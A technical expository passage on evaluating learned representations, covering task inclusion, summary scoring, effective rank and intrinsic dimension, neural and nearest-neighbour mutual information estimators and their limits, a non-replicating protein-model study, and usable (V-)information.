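In *Statistical Deficiency for Task Inclusion Estimation*, Fosse, Béchet and colleagues (2025) extend information sufficiency to the relations between tasks. They test whether the representation a model learns for one task includes the information needed for another. They fine-tune a copy of the same language model for each task and estimate information sufficiency in both directions. If the first model's representations predict the second's better than the second's predict the first's, they infer that the first task includes the second.

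Fosse and colleagues first tested the method on artificial sequences of symbols. One task was to check the first symbol, another to check the last, and a third to check both, so the third includes the other two. They then tested it on five language tasks, including parsing, recognising names and writing summaries. They report that the method gave sound results on the artificial tasks and broadly recovered the order linguists would expect among the language tasks. Exact mutual information is the same in both directions, so the method must be measuring how easily their models can predict one representation from another. This may still help in choosing a set of tasks, because a task that another already includes is unlikely to reveal a new kind of loss. Fosse and colleagues suggest using these relations to build benchmarks with less overlap.

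### Summaries for tasks nobody has named

A summary is also a representation of a text, and its writer often doesn't know what readers will use it for. *COSMIC* (Darrin, Formont and colleagues, 2024) defines a good summary as one that lets readers reach the same conclusions they would reach from the full text. Because the readers' questions are unknown, it proposes scoring a summariser by the mutual information between texts and their summaries.

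The justification is a pair of limits on the error rate for any classification task whose answer depends on the text. The lower limit sets the highest accuracy a reader could reach. For example, if summaries carry only 1 bit about their sources, anyone who uses them to predict a label with 10 equally likely values will be wrong at least 42% of the time. The upper limit, which applies to the best predictor, also falls as mutual information rises.

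But the limits leave a wide range. More mutual information raises what is possible but doesn't ensure that a given reader benefits, and a summariser that retains more information can be worse for a particular question. In the eight-bit record, an encoder that stored only B, C and D would retain 7 bits, but a reader would guess A correctly only half the time, while the label-only encoder retains 1 bit and gives A perfectly.

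In practice, COSMIC converts texts and summaries into vectors with an existing embedder and estimates the mutual information between the vectors. By the data processing inequality, the mutual information between the vectors cannot exceed that between the texts and summaries themselves, and it leaves out details that the embedder drops. The researchers report that the measure predicts performance on later tasks about as well as established summary metrics do, and correlates strongly with metrics trained on human judgments.

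### Measures based on the shape of the representation

Other measures use neither labels nor a second encoder, only the spread of a representation's values. Take the vectors for many inputs and find the perpendicular directions along which they vary. A singular value σ measures the amount of variation in each direction. Dividing each by their total gives shares p that add up to 1, and the effective rank is

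exp(Σ p · ln(1/p)).

Effective rank is the exponential of the entropy of the singular values, each taken as a share of their sum. A representation that varies equally in two directions, and in no others, has an effective rank of 2. If one direction has three times the singular value of the other, the effective rank is 1.75. A related measure, NESum, divides the total variance by the largest variance in any direction, which gives 2 and 1.11 in the same two cases.

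*Information-Theoretic Unsupervised Embedding Quality Evaluation* (Kuznetsov, Butakov and colleagues, ICLR 2026) shows that rank, effective rank and NESum belong to one family, the Rényi entropies. They differ in how much weight they give to the directions with the largest shares of the variation. Rank counts every direction with any variation, while NESum depends only on the largest share.

They compared how well these measures and new ones from information theory, including nonlinear ones, explain why models trained without labels fail to generalise. Linear deficiencies (not deficiency in Le Cam's sense) explained most failures, and measures of clustering or entropy explained less. One such defect is collapse, in which nearly all the variation lies in a few directions. If a representation varies in only three directions, a linear probe can in effect use just three numbers, however long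 the vector is. Having fewer directions also limits the ways a straight boundary can divide the inputs into classes. Kuznetsov and colleagues did find nonlinear measures useful for quantifying how closely models align with each other.

A representation can avoid collapse and still be poor. In *A Comparative Study of Label-free Representation Quality Metrics in Deep Learning*, Arputharaj, Jönsson and Eilertsen (2026) compared label-free measures with linear-probe accuracy for 260 vision models. The correlation between effective rank and accuracy ranged from 0.09 to 0.46 across six image datasets. It was often much higher within one type of architecture, reaching 0.84 among ResNets on CIFAR-100, so effective rank is more useful for comparing similar models. The researchers suspect that it also counts directions that contain only noise.

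The most consistent predictor was intrinsic dimension, the number of coordinates needed to describe the representations locally, even if they lie on a curved surface. It is estimated by comparing each point's distances to its two nearest neighbours. In one dimension, the second neighbour is more than twice as far away as the first for about half the points, but in ten dimensions this is true for only about one in a thousand. Models with lower intrinsic dimension tended to be more accurate, with correlations from −0.18 for recognising scenes to −0.76 for recognising flowers.

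### What agreement with task scores can validate

Low intrinsic dimension is an odd goal for a representation meant to retain a lot of information. An encoder that kept only the class of each image would have a very low intrinsic dimension and excellent accuracy. The finding makes sense if the aim is to predict accuracy, which is how Arputharaj and colleagues present it.

Researchers often recommend new measures on the same grounds. *Topological Metric for Unsupervised Embedding Quality Evaluation* (2025), for example, proposes a measure based on the shape of the cloud of representations, and supports it by showing that it was consistently one of the two measures that correlated best with downstream performance. This is good evidence for someone choosing a model without labelled data, but it is not evidence that the measure tracks information retained. A measure that agreed perfectly with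 accuracy on A would wrongly rank label-only above the noisy copy. Agreement with accuracy on a broader set of tasks is better evidence, but only about the properties that those tasks test.

To validate a measure of retention, researchers need encoders that retain a known amount of information, and they can build some for the eight-bit record. Each encoder below writes every bit it keeps as a separate number, either −1 or 1, except the last, which writes the whole record as one number.

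| Encoder | Effective rank | Information retained (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Full copy | 8 | 8 |
| Noisy copy | 8 | 7.53 |
| Eight coin tosses unrelated to the record | 8 | 0 |
| Whole record as one number from 0 to 255 | 1 | 8 |

Effective rank does not distinguish the full copy from the coin tosses, and it is lowest for an encoder that packs all the features into a single number without losing any information. A linear probe would struggle to read most of the features from that number, so the low effective rank would correctly predict poor probe scores.

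## Can mutual information be estimated reliably?

A direct way to measure how much information a representation retains is to estimate the mutual information, I(X;Z), from a sample of inputs and their representations. We can calculate it exactly for the eight-bit record because we know the probability of every record and code. For photographs or text, researchers have only examples, and the error in an estimate can be larger than the mutual information itself.

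The simplest estimator counts how often each value and each pair of values occurs, then treats these frequencies as probabilities. With 100 random records and their codes, it gives about 6.3 bits on average for the full copy, instead of 8. For a code made of eight coin tosses unrelated to the record, it gives about 5.9 bits instead of 0. There are 65,536 possible pairs of record and code, so almost every pair in the sample occurs only once, and the coin tosses seem to identify the record. Even with a million records, the estimate for the coin tosses would be about 0.05 bits.

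Continuous data make counting harder, because someone first has to sort the values into bins. With ten bins for each number, a list of 20 numbers has 10²⁰ possible combinations. Abdelaleem, Martini and Nemenman (2025), in *Accurate Estimation of Mutual Information in High Dimensional Data*, note that traditional methods often break down beyond about ten dimensions, counting both variables. (Researchers also have to say what noise or rounding they assume, since a deterministic encoder with continuous outputs typically retains infinite information.)

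### Counting neighbours

Kraskov, Stögbauer and Grassberger (2004), in *Estimating Mutual Information*, replace fixed bins with neighbourhoods that shrink where data are plentiful. Their method takes N pairs of inputs and representations. The distance between two pairs is the distance between their inputs or between their representations, whichever is larger. For each pair, the method finds the distance to its k-th nearest neighbour. It then counts how many other inputs lie within that distance, n_x, and how many other representations do, n_z. The estimate, in nats, is

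I(X;Z) ≈ ψ(k) + ψ(N) − average of [ψ(n_x + 1) + ψ(n_z + 1)],

where ψ is the digamma function, which is close to the natural logarithm for large numbers.

If the variables are unrelated, nearby inputs rarely have nearby representations. The neighbourhood must then be wide to contain k pairs, so n_x and n_z are large and the estimate is low. For example, with N = 1,000 and k = 3, a pair with counts of 50 and 40 contributes 0.21 nats, while a pair with counts of 5 and 4 contributes 4.6 nats.

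Mutual information could also be computed from separate estimates of H(X), H(Z) and their joint entropy, each based on distances to k-th nearest neighbours. But the k-th neighbour is further away in the joint space than in either space alone, so the three estimates would smooth the data over different distances and their errors would not cancel. Using the same distance for all three removes much of this error. In every case Kraskov and colleagues tried, the resulting estimate averaged zero for independent variables, although they could not prove that it always would.

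The method works less well when variables are strongly dependent. It assumes that the density of points is constant within each neighbourhood, but the points then lie along a narrow band that leaves most of the neighbourhood empty, as *Efficient Estimation of Mutual Information for Strongly Dependent Variables* (2014) illustrates. The estimate also can't exceed ψ(N) − ψ(k), because each count is at least k − 1. With 10,000 samples and k = 3, that limit is 8.3 nats, or 12 bits.

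### Training a critic

Neural estimators usually train a critic, T(x,z), a network that gives high scores to real pairs and low scores to mixed pairs, in which the representation comes from a different, randomly chosen input. Poole, Ozair and colleagues (2019), in *On Variational Bounds of Mutual Information*, derive the main versions from one idea. Mutual information is the average of log[p(x|z)/p(x)] over real pairs. Replacing the unknown p(x|z) with any other distribution q(x|z) can only lower the average, so the result is a lower bound. They choose

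q(x|z) = p(x) · e^T(x,z) / S(z),

where S(z) is the average of e^T(x,z) over all inputs and makes the probabilities add up to 1. The unknown p(x) then cancels, leaving

I(X;Z) ≥ E_real[T] − E[log S(z)].

The last term is hard to calculate, so the estimators replace it with something larger, which lowers the bound but keeps it valid. The average of a logarithm is at most the logarithm of the average. This gives the Donsker–Varadhan bound, which the estimator MINE uses:

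I(X;Z) ≥ E_real[T] − log E_mixed[e^T].

NWJ, named after Nguyen, Wainwright and Jordan, uses the fact that log S is at most S/e:

I(X;Z) ≥ E_real[T] − E_mixed[e^(T−1)].

With an ideal critic and unlimited data, both bounds equal the true mutual information. For the label-only encoder, MINE's ideal critic assigns a score T of ln 2 to pairs whose stored bit matches A and an extremely low score to all others. Real pairs always match, so their average score is ln 2. Among mixed pairs, e^T is 2 half the time and practically 0 otherwise, so its average is 1, and the logarithm of that average is 0. The bound is therefore ln 2 nats, or 1 bit.

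For the full copy, the ideal critic gives matching pairs a score of ln 256. Among mixed pairs, e^T is 256 for one pair in 256 on average and practically 0 for the rest, so its average is again 1. But a sample of 100 mixed pairs has a 68% chance of containing no match. The sample average is then almost zero, its logarithm is a large negative number, and MINE gives far more than 8 bits. Poole and colleagues point out that, for this reason, a MINE estimate calculated from samples is neither a lower nor an upper bound. NWJ estimates equal their target bound on average, but vary widely from sample to sample. A later estimator, SMILE, clips T before calculating e^T, which limits the influence of extreme scores but adds some bias.

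InfoNCE takes a batch of B real pairs and tests how well the critic can pick out each input's own representation from all B representations:

I(X;Z) ≥ E[(1/B) Σᵢ log( e^T(xᵢ,zᵢ) / ((1/B) Σⱼ e^T(xᵢ,zⱼ)) )].

The InfoNCE estimate equals log B minus the log loss of a classifier choosing among the B representations in a batch, the same kind of loss that SimCLR minimises. Log loss can't be negative, so the estimate can't exceed log B, however good the classifier is. With a batch of 128, the limit is log₂ 128 = 7 bits, and each further bit requires doubling the batch. *Symmetries and phase diagrams with real-space mutual information neural estimation* (2021) gives a short proof of this limit, though the limit did not matter for its application because the true values were at most a few bits.

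Even an ideal critic with batches of 128 would average only 6.55 bits for the full copy, because the same record sometimes appears twice in a batch. An encoder that retained 1,000 bits could score at most 7 bits, so the estimate would hardly distinguish the two.

These estimators trade bias against variance. InfoNCE has low variance but underestimates mutual information when it is high, while NWJ has less bias but high variance. Poole and colleagues combined them into a family of bounds with a parameter α between 0 and 1, which raises the maximum estimate to log(B/α) but increases the variance. *Contrastive Predictive Coding Done Right for Mutual Information Estimation* (2025) modifies InfoNCE differently. As the number of comparisons grows, its method behaves like a family of bounds ranging from Donsker–Varadhan, the tightest, to NWJ, the loosest.

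If the encoder adds noise with a known distribution, p(z|x), bounding the mutual information does not require training a critic. Poole and colleagues obtain a lower bound by comparing p(zᵢ|xᵢ) with its average over all inputs in the batch, and an upper bound by leaving xᵢ out of that average. But the two bounds can be far apart. For the noisy copy of the eight-bit record, the upper bound is infinite because some batches contain no other record that could have produced a given code.

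### Modelling the distributions

Instead of comparing real and mixed pairs, researchers can model the data themselves. McAllester and Stratos (2020), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, propose estimating the two entropies in

I(X;Z) = H(X) − H(X|Z).

One way to estimate the mutual information between X and Z is to train two models, one to predict X without Z and one to predict X from Z. The first model's average log loss estimates the entropy of X, the second's estimates the entropy of X given Z, and the difference estimates the mutual information. Averaged over enough new examples, each loss is an upper bound on its entropy, but the difference between two upper bounds isn't a bound in either direction. A poor first model makes the estimate too high, and a poor second model makes it too low. For a task label whose entropy is known, only the second model is needed,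 and the estimate is a lower bound, which is the log-loss guarantee on label information.

McAllester and Stratos compared estimators on pairs of correlated 128-dimensional Gaussian variables. They trained every estimator for 3,000 steps on fresh batches of 128 pairs. The table gives some of the results, in nats.

| Estimator | True value 4.13 | True value 18.41 | True value 106.29 |
|---|---|---|---|
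| MINE | 2.57 | 9.38 | 34.56 |
| NWJ | 1.99 | 9.25 | 50.46 |
| InfoNCE | 2.73 | 4.82 | 4.85 |
| Difference of entropies | 4.19 | 18.38 | 104.18 |

InfoNCE stopped at its ceiling, ln 128 = 4.85 nats. Only the difference of entropies came close to the largest value. But these were favourable conditions, because the researchers used the true answers to tune every estimator, and the models in the last row had the same Gaussian form as the data. (Models with a slightly wrong form did just as well.)

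They then tried the method on text, where the true mutual information is unknown. It gave 120 bits for pairs of related news articles and 55 bits for English sentences and their German translations. After they shuffled the pairs, the estimates were −2.4 and −2.6 bits. Mutual information can't be negative, so these values give a rough idea of the error.

Normalising flows can simplify the data before estimation. One flow reshapes the inputs and another reshapes the representations, each into a simple distribution such as a Gaussian. Because flows are reversible, they leave mutual information unchanged, and the estimate for the reshaped variables also applies to the originals. If the two are jointly Gaussian, it is

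I = −½ Σ log(1 − ρᵢ²),

where the ρᵢ are canonical correlations, the correlations between matched directions in the two spaces.

The formula can fail when two variables are each Gaussian but not jointly Gaussian. For example, if X is Gaussian with mean zero and Z is X with its sign flipped at random half the time, then Z is also Gaussian and its correlation with X is zero. The formula therefore gives zero, although Z determines the absolute value of X exactly. More flexible models of the relation between the variables reduce this error but are harder to fit.

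Diffusion-based estimators such as MINDE add noise to the data in small steps. At each noise level, a network learns the score, the direction in which the probability density rises fastest. MINDE's conditional version learns one score for the noisy representation alone, s(z_t), and another for someone who also knows the input, s(z_t|x). If the input gives no information about the representation, the scores are identical. Otherwise, the mutual information is approximately the total squared difference between them over all noise levels:

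I(X;Z) ≈ ∫ ½ g(t)² · E‖s(z_t|x) − s(z_t)‖² dt,

where g(t) sets how fast the noise grows. *MINDE* (2023) reports that the method beat its competitors on most of a set of difficult test distributions. It has no ceiling like InfoNCE's, but someone has to train a full diffusion model to use it.

### The limit on guaranteed lower bounds

Better estimators can't remove every obstacle. McAllester and Stratos consider any procedure that takes N samples and returns a lower bound on mutual information. They require only that the bound be valid with at least 99% probability, whatever distribution the samples come from. They prove that, for N of at least 50, such a procedure returns at most

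2 ln N + 5 nats

with at least 96% probability. For a million samples, this is 32.6 nats, or about 47 bits. Doubling the sample adds only 2 bits, so guaranteeing 1,000 bits would take about 10¹⁴⁹ samples.

A cautious procedure can't guarantee a lower bound on mutual information above ln N from N samples, because the samples may miss rare events. An event with probability 1/N has at least a one-in-four chance of not appearing in them. Suppose a MINE critic T scores every real pair F and every mixed pair in the sample 0. The estimate is then F, however large F is. But one mixed pair in N might also score F, and the sample could easily have missed such pairs. In that case the true average of e^T over mixed pairs is at least e^F/N, so the true bound is at most F − ln(e^F/N) = ln N.

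The general proof uses the entropy H(X), which mutual information can't exceed when the variables are discrete. A valid lower bound on mutual information is therefore also a valid lower bound on entropy. (The result extends to continuous variables because binning can approximate their mutual information as closely as desired.) If N sampled inputs are all different, they could come from a practically unlimited set of values, but they could also come from a set of only a few dozen times N² equally likely values. This is because of the birthday paradox: repeats become likely only when the sample size approaches the square root of the number of possible values.

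To cover unequal probabilities, McAllester and Stratos start with any distribution and build a smaller one that is hard to tell from it. They keep the kN² most common values and replace the rest with kN² equally likely values that share the remaining probability. The rarer values are unlikely to repeat in a sample from either distribution, so the pattern of repeats looks the same. The new distribution has only 2kN² values, so its entropy is at most ln(2kN²) nats. A procedure that is valid for every distribution must usually give a result below that limit for the new distribution. Because the two are hard to tell apart, its result must usually be below the limit for the original as well. With k at about 34, the limit is 2 ln N + 4.2, which is within the stated 2 ln N + 5.

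This result contradicts an earlier theorem that MINE is accurate with a moderate number of samples. McAllester and Stratos found an error in the theorem's proof.

The limit applies only to "distribution-free" procedures, which assume nothing about the data. Suppose each input is a string of 1,000 bits, and we know that all strings are equally likely because we generated them. If a decoder recovers the entire string from the representation in 1,000 tests out of 1,000, we can be 99% confident that its error rate is below 0.5%. The simpler form of Fano's inequality then implies that the representation retains at least about 994 bits, a bound we obtained from 1,000 samples. Someone who didn't know how the strings were generated could not rule out that they came from a list of a few million, in which case the representation would need only about 22 bits to identify each one.

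The limit also does not rule out accurate estimates that come without guarantees. The difference of entropies came within about 2 nats of the true 106, although no distribution-free lower bound could have reached that value with the same data. Its accuracy depended on models that fitted the data well. For natural images, a better model might always capture a pattern that the current one misses and so lower the estimated entropy.

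### Which estimators do best

Foresti, Franzese and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Diverse and Comprehensive Benchmarks for Mutual Information Estimation*, tested nearest-neighbour, critic-based and diffusion-based estimators on data with known mutual information. They built the tests using copulas, which describe how two variables depend on each other separately from how each is distributed. This let them make the dependence or the individual distributions more complicated and still know the true mutual information.

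Estimators have been tested on real images by drawing two class labels with a chosen amount of mutual information, then replacing each label with a random image from that class. If each image reveals its class and the two images are otherwise unrelated, the mutual information between the images equals that between the labels. The same test has been run with brightness levels instead of classes.

No type of estimator won everywhere.

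| Data | Best type | What happened to the others |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic variables with 1 to 3 dimensions | Nearest-neighbour | Critics were less accurate, especially at high values, and took more computation |
| Synthetic variables with many dimensions and high mutual information | Diffusion | Critics gave values that were far too low |
| CIFAR-10 images compressed to 512 numbers | Critics | Nearest-neighbour methods ran out of time, and diffusion was numerically unstable |

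On the compressed CIFAR-10 images, MINE and InfoNCE were wrong by at most 0.05 nats for true values between 0 and 2.3 nats. When the images were compressed further, to 16 numbers, Kraskov and colleagues' method was wrong by at most 0.01 nats. But the critic-based estimators failed completely on uncompressed CIFAR-10 images. On uncompressed handwritten digits with 2.3 nats of shared class information, MINE's error was 0.40 nats and NWJ's was 1.36 nats.

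Foresti and colleagues therefore recommend compressing data before estimation, even for neural methods. This suits their test because the images share only a class label or a brightness level, and the compressed features keep that information. Compression is riskier when measuring how much of an image an encoder retains because, by the data processing inequality, the estimate can't include information lost in compression. If we compressed the eight-bit record to A before comparing it with its codes, the full-copy and label-only codes would both appear to retain 1 bit.

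The diffusion estimators needed the most data and tended to overestimate mutual information when they had little. They also lost information because they always work with slightly noisy data, so they miss any dependence that disappears when a little noise is added. Earlier work had overlooked this problem. With 64 dimensions and a true value of 128 nats, MINDE estimated about 100 nats for correlated Gaussian variables, but only about 50 for variables with the same dependence and uniform distributions.

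Every estimator levelled off at high mutual information, even for pairs of Gaussian variables, whose mutual information depends only on their correlation. A small error in the correlation produces an error about e^(2I) times as large in the estimate, where I is the mutual information in nats. At 5 nats, this factor is about 22,000. At about 6.6 nats, the correlation is within a millionth of 1, a difference that single-precision arithmetic can barely represent.

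### Conditions for success in high dimensions

The sample size limits what anyone can guarantee, but estimates of a few bits can still be accurate. In their main test, Abdelaleem and colleagues started with ten pairs of correlated numbers that shared 4 bits in total. They passed each side through a fixed random network that turned its ten numbers into 500, then tested whether an estimator could recover the 4 bits from the two sets of 500 numbers.

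They found that estimation works only when the shared information depends on few underlying dimensions, the critic is flexible enough to represent them, and there is enough data to cover them. In their tests, the number of underlying dimensions mattered much more than the number of measured ones. With 10 underlying dimensions, a few hundred samples were enough. With 100, about 100,000 samples recovered only part of the 4 bits of mutual information, and with 500 the estimates were worse still. Their theory for Gaussian data suggests that the number of samples needed to detect any information grows with the square of the number of underlying dimensions.

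They combined these findings into a procedure.

1. Start with InfoNCE, which is the most stable. If the estimate approaches the logarithm of the batch size, use larger batches or switch to SMILE.
2. Use a critic that compresses each variable separately to a short list of numbers and then compares the lists.
3. During training, track the estimate on held-out data and stop where it peaks. Report the estimate on the training data at that point.
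4. Lengthen the critic's lists until the estimate stops rising.
5. Repeat the estimate on halves, thirds and smaller fractions of the data, down to tenths. Plot the results against the number of parts.
6. If the points lie close to a straight line, extend the line to the value it predicts for unlimited data, and report this with an interval. Otherwise, report that the estimate failed.

Step 3 reports the training estimate because the held-out estimate tends to be too low, since a critic trained on one sample is not the best critic for another. Performance on training data is usually too optimistic, but in their tests the training estimate taken where the held-out estimate peaked was closer to the true value. It is not a guaranteed lower bound, however, and it depends on the critic being nearly ideal.

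The table shows estimates of the 4 bits from this procedure and other recent methods. GAN-DIME trains a critic to learn log-ratios and then averages them, while latent MI first compresses each variable separately.

| Estimator | 256 samples (bits) | 16,384 samples (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| InfoNCE with the procedure | 4.1 ± 0.2 | 3.7 ± 0.1 |
| GAN-DIME | 1.14 ± 0.15 | 3.51 ± 0.06 |
| Latent MI | 0.65 | 1.6 |
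| MINDE (two versions) | failed | 131 and 412 |

The nearest-neighbour method gave between 1 and 2.8 bits, depending on its settings. MINDE's results look very different from those in the benchmark by Foresti and colleagues. It did well there in high dimensions, but those tests used about 100,000 samples.

An accurate estimate from 256 samples of 500-dimensional data is impressive. But the estimate from the larger sample, 3.7 ± 0.1, is three error bars below the true value, so the intervals do not cover every source of error. The check for a straight line can also miss a failure. With 256 samples, GAN-DIME passed it even though its estimate was little more than a quarter of the true value. The points deviated from the line in a visible pattern, so the researchers added a step to inspect these deviations.

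Abdelaleem and colleagues also tested real images. They paired different pictures of the same handwritten digit and altered each differently, so that the two shared only the digit's identity, which amounts to 3.3 bits. With 16,384 pairs, the procedure gave an estimate of 3.13 ± 0.12 bits. For similar pairs of CIFAR-100 photographs, estimates approached about 4 bits, below the maximum of 6.6. They attribute the gap to classes that look alike.

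These results are encouraging for estimating label information, I(Z;Y), and information about simple properties of the input, which usually involve only a few bits, but less so for estimating the information retained, I(X;Z). The more varied the details an encoder preserves, the more underlying dimensions the input and representation share, and the estimator has to find these dimensions. The experiments also went no higher than about 10 bits, while a photograph may contain many thousands.

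### An estimate that did not replicate

*When Can You Trust Neural Critics?* (Rahimimovassagh, Karwowski and Yousefi, 2026) reports an apparent finding about retained information that disappeared when the researchers repeated the work. They had studied how ESM-2, a language model trained on protein sequences, represents epistasis, in which the effect of one mutation depends on which others are present. Their data covered 149,361 variants of a small protein, GB1, with mutations at four sites. They asked whether the model's later layers lose more information about interactions among three or four sites than about the effects of single sites and pairs.

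One study trained a MINE critic for each layer to estimate the mutual information between the model's representation and the measured effects. It defined retention as the estimate at the final layer divided by the highest estimate at any layer. Average retention was 0.107 lower for the complex interactions than for the simple ones, which suggested that the model lost the complex interactions. When the analysis was repeated with the same code, data and random seeds, the difference shrank from −0.107 to −0.017. It changed sign with other reasonable ways of forming the mixed pairs of representations and effects that MINE compares with the real pairs.

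They traced much of the instability to the definition of retention, which used the highest of 31 noisy estimates. The highest estimate is usually too high, because it tends to be one with a large positive error. When they instead compared average estimates at a single fixed layer, the results varied much less across seeds. With this comparison, MINE, SMILE and another estimator with clipped scores gave consistent signs across three seeds, but InfoNCE did not.

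Some of the variation came from the computing environment. For one layer and one combination of sites, the original run gave −0.064 nats and the repeat gave +0.623. Rahimimovassagh and colleagues then ran the same code with the same seed on two machines. One reproduced the first number exactly and the other reproduced the second. The machines differed in their graphics processors and in other ways, and this was a single case, so the cause is uncertain.

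They then tested whether stable estimates were accurate. They generated artificial representations of 4,096 and 5,120 numbers, the sizes used by two other protein models. Each representation was random noise plus a signal along one direction, with 0.589 nats of mutual information in the strongest case. They trained the critics on 7,352 examples. As a control, they gave another critic only the component along the true signal direction. The table shows average estimates in nats for the strongest signal.

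| Estimator | 4,096 numbers | 5,120 numbers |
|---|---|---|
| MINE | 0.140 | 0.118 |
| MINE with clipped scores | 0.170 | 0.130 |
| SMILE | 0.151 | 0.118 |
| Critic given the signal direction | 0.582 | 0.550 |
| True value | 0.589 | 0.589 |

The ordinary critics recovered only 20% to 29% of the information, although they ranked strong and weak signals correctly and gave stable results across seeds. The critic given the signal direction recovered 93% to 99%, so the information was there, but the ordinary critics did not learn to extract it. The limit of McAllester and Stratos can't explain the shortfall, because it is about 23 nats for 7,352 samples. The control both reveals the direction and reduces the input to a single number, so it does not show which of these changes the ordinary critics needed.

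Because of this failure, an encoder whose signal is easier for a critic to find will get a higher estimate than another encoder that retains the same amount of information. Repeating the experiment with new seeds would reproduce the wrong ranking.

### Checks before reporting an estimate

Rahimimovassagh and colleagues and Abdelaleem and colleagues each recommend a set of checks. Together with the other results, they suggest that an estimate should pass at least these:

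- It should be well below the method's ceiling. For InfoNCE the ceiling is the logarithm of the batch size, and for nearest-neighbour methods it is roughly the logarithm of the sample size.
- It should fall to about zero when the researcher shuffles the pairs. Simple counting fails this check on 100 eight-bit records, since it gives 5.9 bits for unrelated coin tosses.
- The same method should recover a known signal in artificial data with the same number of dimensions and samples. This is the check that exposed the critics in the protein study.
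- It should change little, or in a predictable way, when the researcher uses only part of the data.
- It should survive new random seeds, complete reruns and different ways of forming mixed pairs. Rahimimovassagh and colleagues ask for at least three independent replications and two ways of forming the pairs.
- An estimator of a different type should give a similar answer.
- It should respect the data processing inequality. If the researcher adds noise to a representation or deletes part of it, the estimate should not rise.

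An InfoNCE estimate at its ceiling can still serve as a rough lower bound on the mutual information if it comes from held-out data. If an estimate fails one of the other checks, reporting the failure is safer than reporting the number.

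## How can a measure count only the information that can be used?

An encrypted message can have full mutual information with the plan it hides and still be useless to a reader without the key. In *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020) instead measure how much a specified family of predictors can learn. They call this measure V-information, where V is the family. It is also known as usable information.

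### Predicting with and without the representation

Each predictor in the family gives a probability for every value of the target Y, either after seeing the representation Z or after seeing nothing. Let H_V(Y|Z) be the lowest average log loss that the family can achieve with Z, and H_V(Y) the lowest it can achieve without Z. Usable information is the difference:

I_V(Z→Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y|Z).

The family must include predictors that ignore Z. If one predictor sometimes gives a 70% chance of rain, the family must also include one that always gives 70%. Neural networks usually satisfy this condition, because setting the weights on the input to zero makes the output constant. When the condition holds, access to Z can't make the best prediction worse, so usable information is never negative. It is zero if Z and Y are independent.

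If the family of predictors is unrestricted, usable information equals mutual information. The family then includes the predictor that gives the true probabilities, so its lowest loss is H(Y|Z) with Z and H(Y) without it, and the difference is I(Z;Y).

Restricting the family of predictors normally makes the usable information smaller than the mutual information. Mutual information is a guaranteed upper limit only if the family includes a predictor that always assigns each value of Y its true frequency. Suppose Y is whether a patient has a disease that affects 1% of patients, Z records the diagnosis, and the predictors can only answer "certainly healthy", "certainly ill" or "50–50". A wrong answer given with certainty has infinite log loss, so the best strategy without Z is always to answer "50–50", with a loss of 1 bit. With Z, the loss is zero. The usable information is therefore 1 bit,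 although the entropy of Y, and so the mutual information, is only 0.081 bits.

Some familiar statistics are special cases of usable information. If Y is a number and the predictors are linear functions with Gaussian errors of a fixed size, usable information is proportional to the variance in Y that a linear regression explains. *When Does Text Inform?* (2026) uses R², the share of variance explained, to measure how much text adds to the past values of a time series when forecasting it. The paper notes that the result depends on how an encoder represents the text, whereas mutual information describes the underlying distribution.

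### The mixed copy as a cipher

The mixed copy of the eight-bit record stores both B and A XOR B, which is A encrypted with B as the key. Parity-only stores the encrypted bit without the key. The table gives the information about A in bits. The linear probe is logistic regression, and the nonlinear probe is a network with a small hidden layer.

| Encoder | Mutual information | Usable by a linear probe | Usable by a small nonlinear probe |
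|---|---|---|---|
| Label-only | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Full copy | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Mixed copy | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Noisy copy | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| Parity-only | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Usable information distinguishes the full copy from the mixed copy, which mutual information could not do. Comparing the two probes also distinguishes the mixed copy, where A is present but hard to read, from parity-only, where no probe could find A.

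The linear probe scores zero on the mixed copy even though the best straight boundary classifies A correctly 75% of the time. That boundary separates one of the four combinations of the first two stored bits from the other three. On the side with one combination, A is certain. On the other side, the best guess is right two times out of three. A probe that could draw this boundary and assign any probability to each side would have an average loss of 0.69 bits, which makes 0.31 bits usable. Logistic regression can't do this, because its probabilities follow a fixed S-shaped curve. If the curve is steep enough to imitate a sharp boundary, the probabilities are close to 0 or 1 on both sides, and mistakes produce large losses. Two researchers could therefore both describe their probes as linear and report 0 and 0.31 bits for the same representation.

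### How processing can increase usable information

By the data processing inequality, no calculation on Z can increase its mutual information with Y, but a calculation can increase the usable information. For example, replacing the first stored bit of the mixed copy with the XOR of the first two turns it into the full copy and raises the information a linear probe can use from 0 to 1 bit. Deciphering a message likewise increases the information a reader can use. As Zhang, Behzad and colleagues (2024) point out in *Data Checklist*, such a calculation creates no new information but makes existing information more usable. The later layers of an ordinary network also make information more usable for a linear probe.

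Unlike mutual information, usable information also depends on which variable is used to predict the other. Multiplying two large prime numbers is easy, but nobody knows a fast way to recover them from their product. So for predictors with limited computing time, the primes provide much more usable information about the product than the product does about the primes.

Xu and colleagues illustrate the difference between mutual information and usable information with videos of handwritten digits moving according to fixed rules. Every pair of frames has the same mutual information, so it can't be used to work out their order. When the family of predictors was an image-prediction network, nearby frames generally had more usable information about each other than distant ones. This let them recover the order of frames fewer than nine steps apart.

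### Estimating usable information from samples

Restricting the predictors also makes estimation easier. Xu and colleagues bound the error of an estimate that finds the family's lowest average loss on N examples, with and without the representation. With probability at least 1 − 2δ, the error in nats is at most

4R + 2B·√(2·ln(1/δ)/N).

B is a limit on the size of the log-probabilities. R is the family's Rademacher complexity, which measures how well its predictors can fit random noise in N examples. R typically shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, as the second term does, so quadrupling the data halves the bound.

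For example, if no predictor gives any class a probability below 1%, B is 4.6 nats. At 95% confidence, the second term is then 0.25 nats with 10,000 examples and 0.025 nats with a million. The first term depends on the family and may be very large for a big neural network. The result doesn't conflict with McAllester and Stratos's limit on guaranteed lower bounds for mutual information, because it concerns a different quantity. The choice of family also provides the assumptions that a distribution-free estimate lacks.

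With neural networks, training may also fail to find the best predictor in the family. Zhang and colleagues follow the usual practice of fine-tuning one copy of a model with the input and another with an empty input, then comparing their losses on held-out examples. In their test on a dataset where a model has to decide whether one sentence follows from another, the sentences provided 0.969 bits of usable information, averaged over the tokens of the answer. The words that the two sentences shared provided 0.289 bits on their own, so the model could do part of the task by looking for overlap.

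The same comparison can be made for a single example. If the probability of the true answer rises from 25% without the input to 50% with it, the input provided 1 bit. The value is negative if the input lowers that probability. These pointwise values could help find the rare inputs for which a representation fails, which an average would hide.

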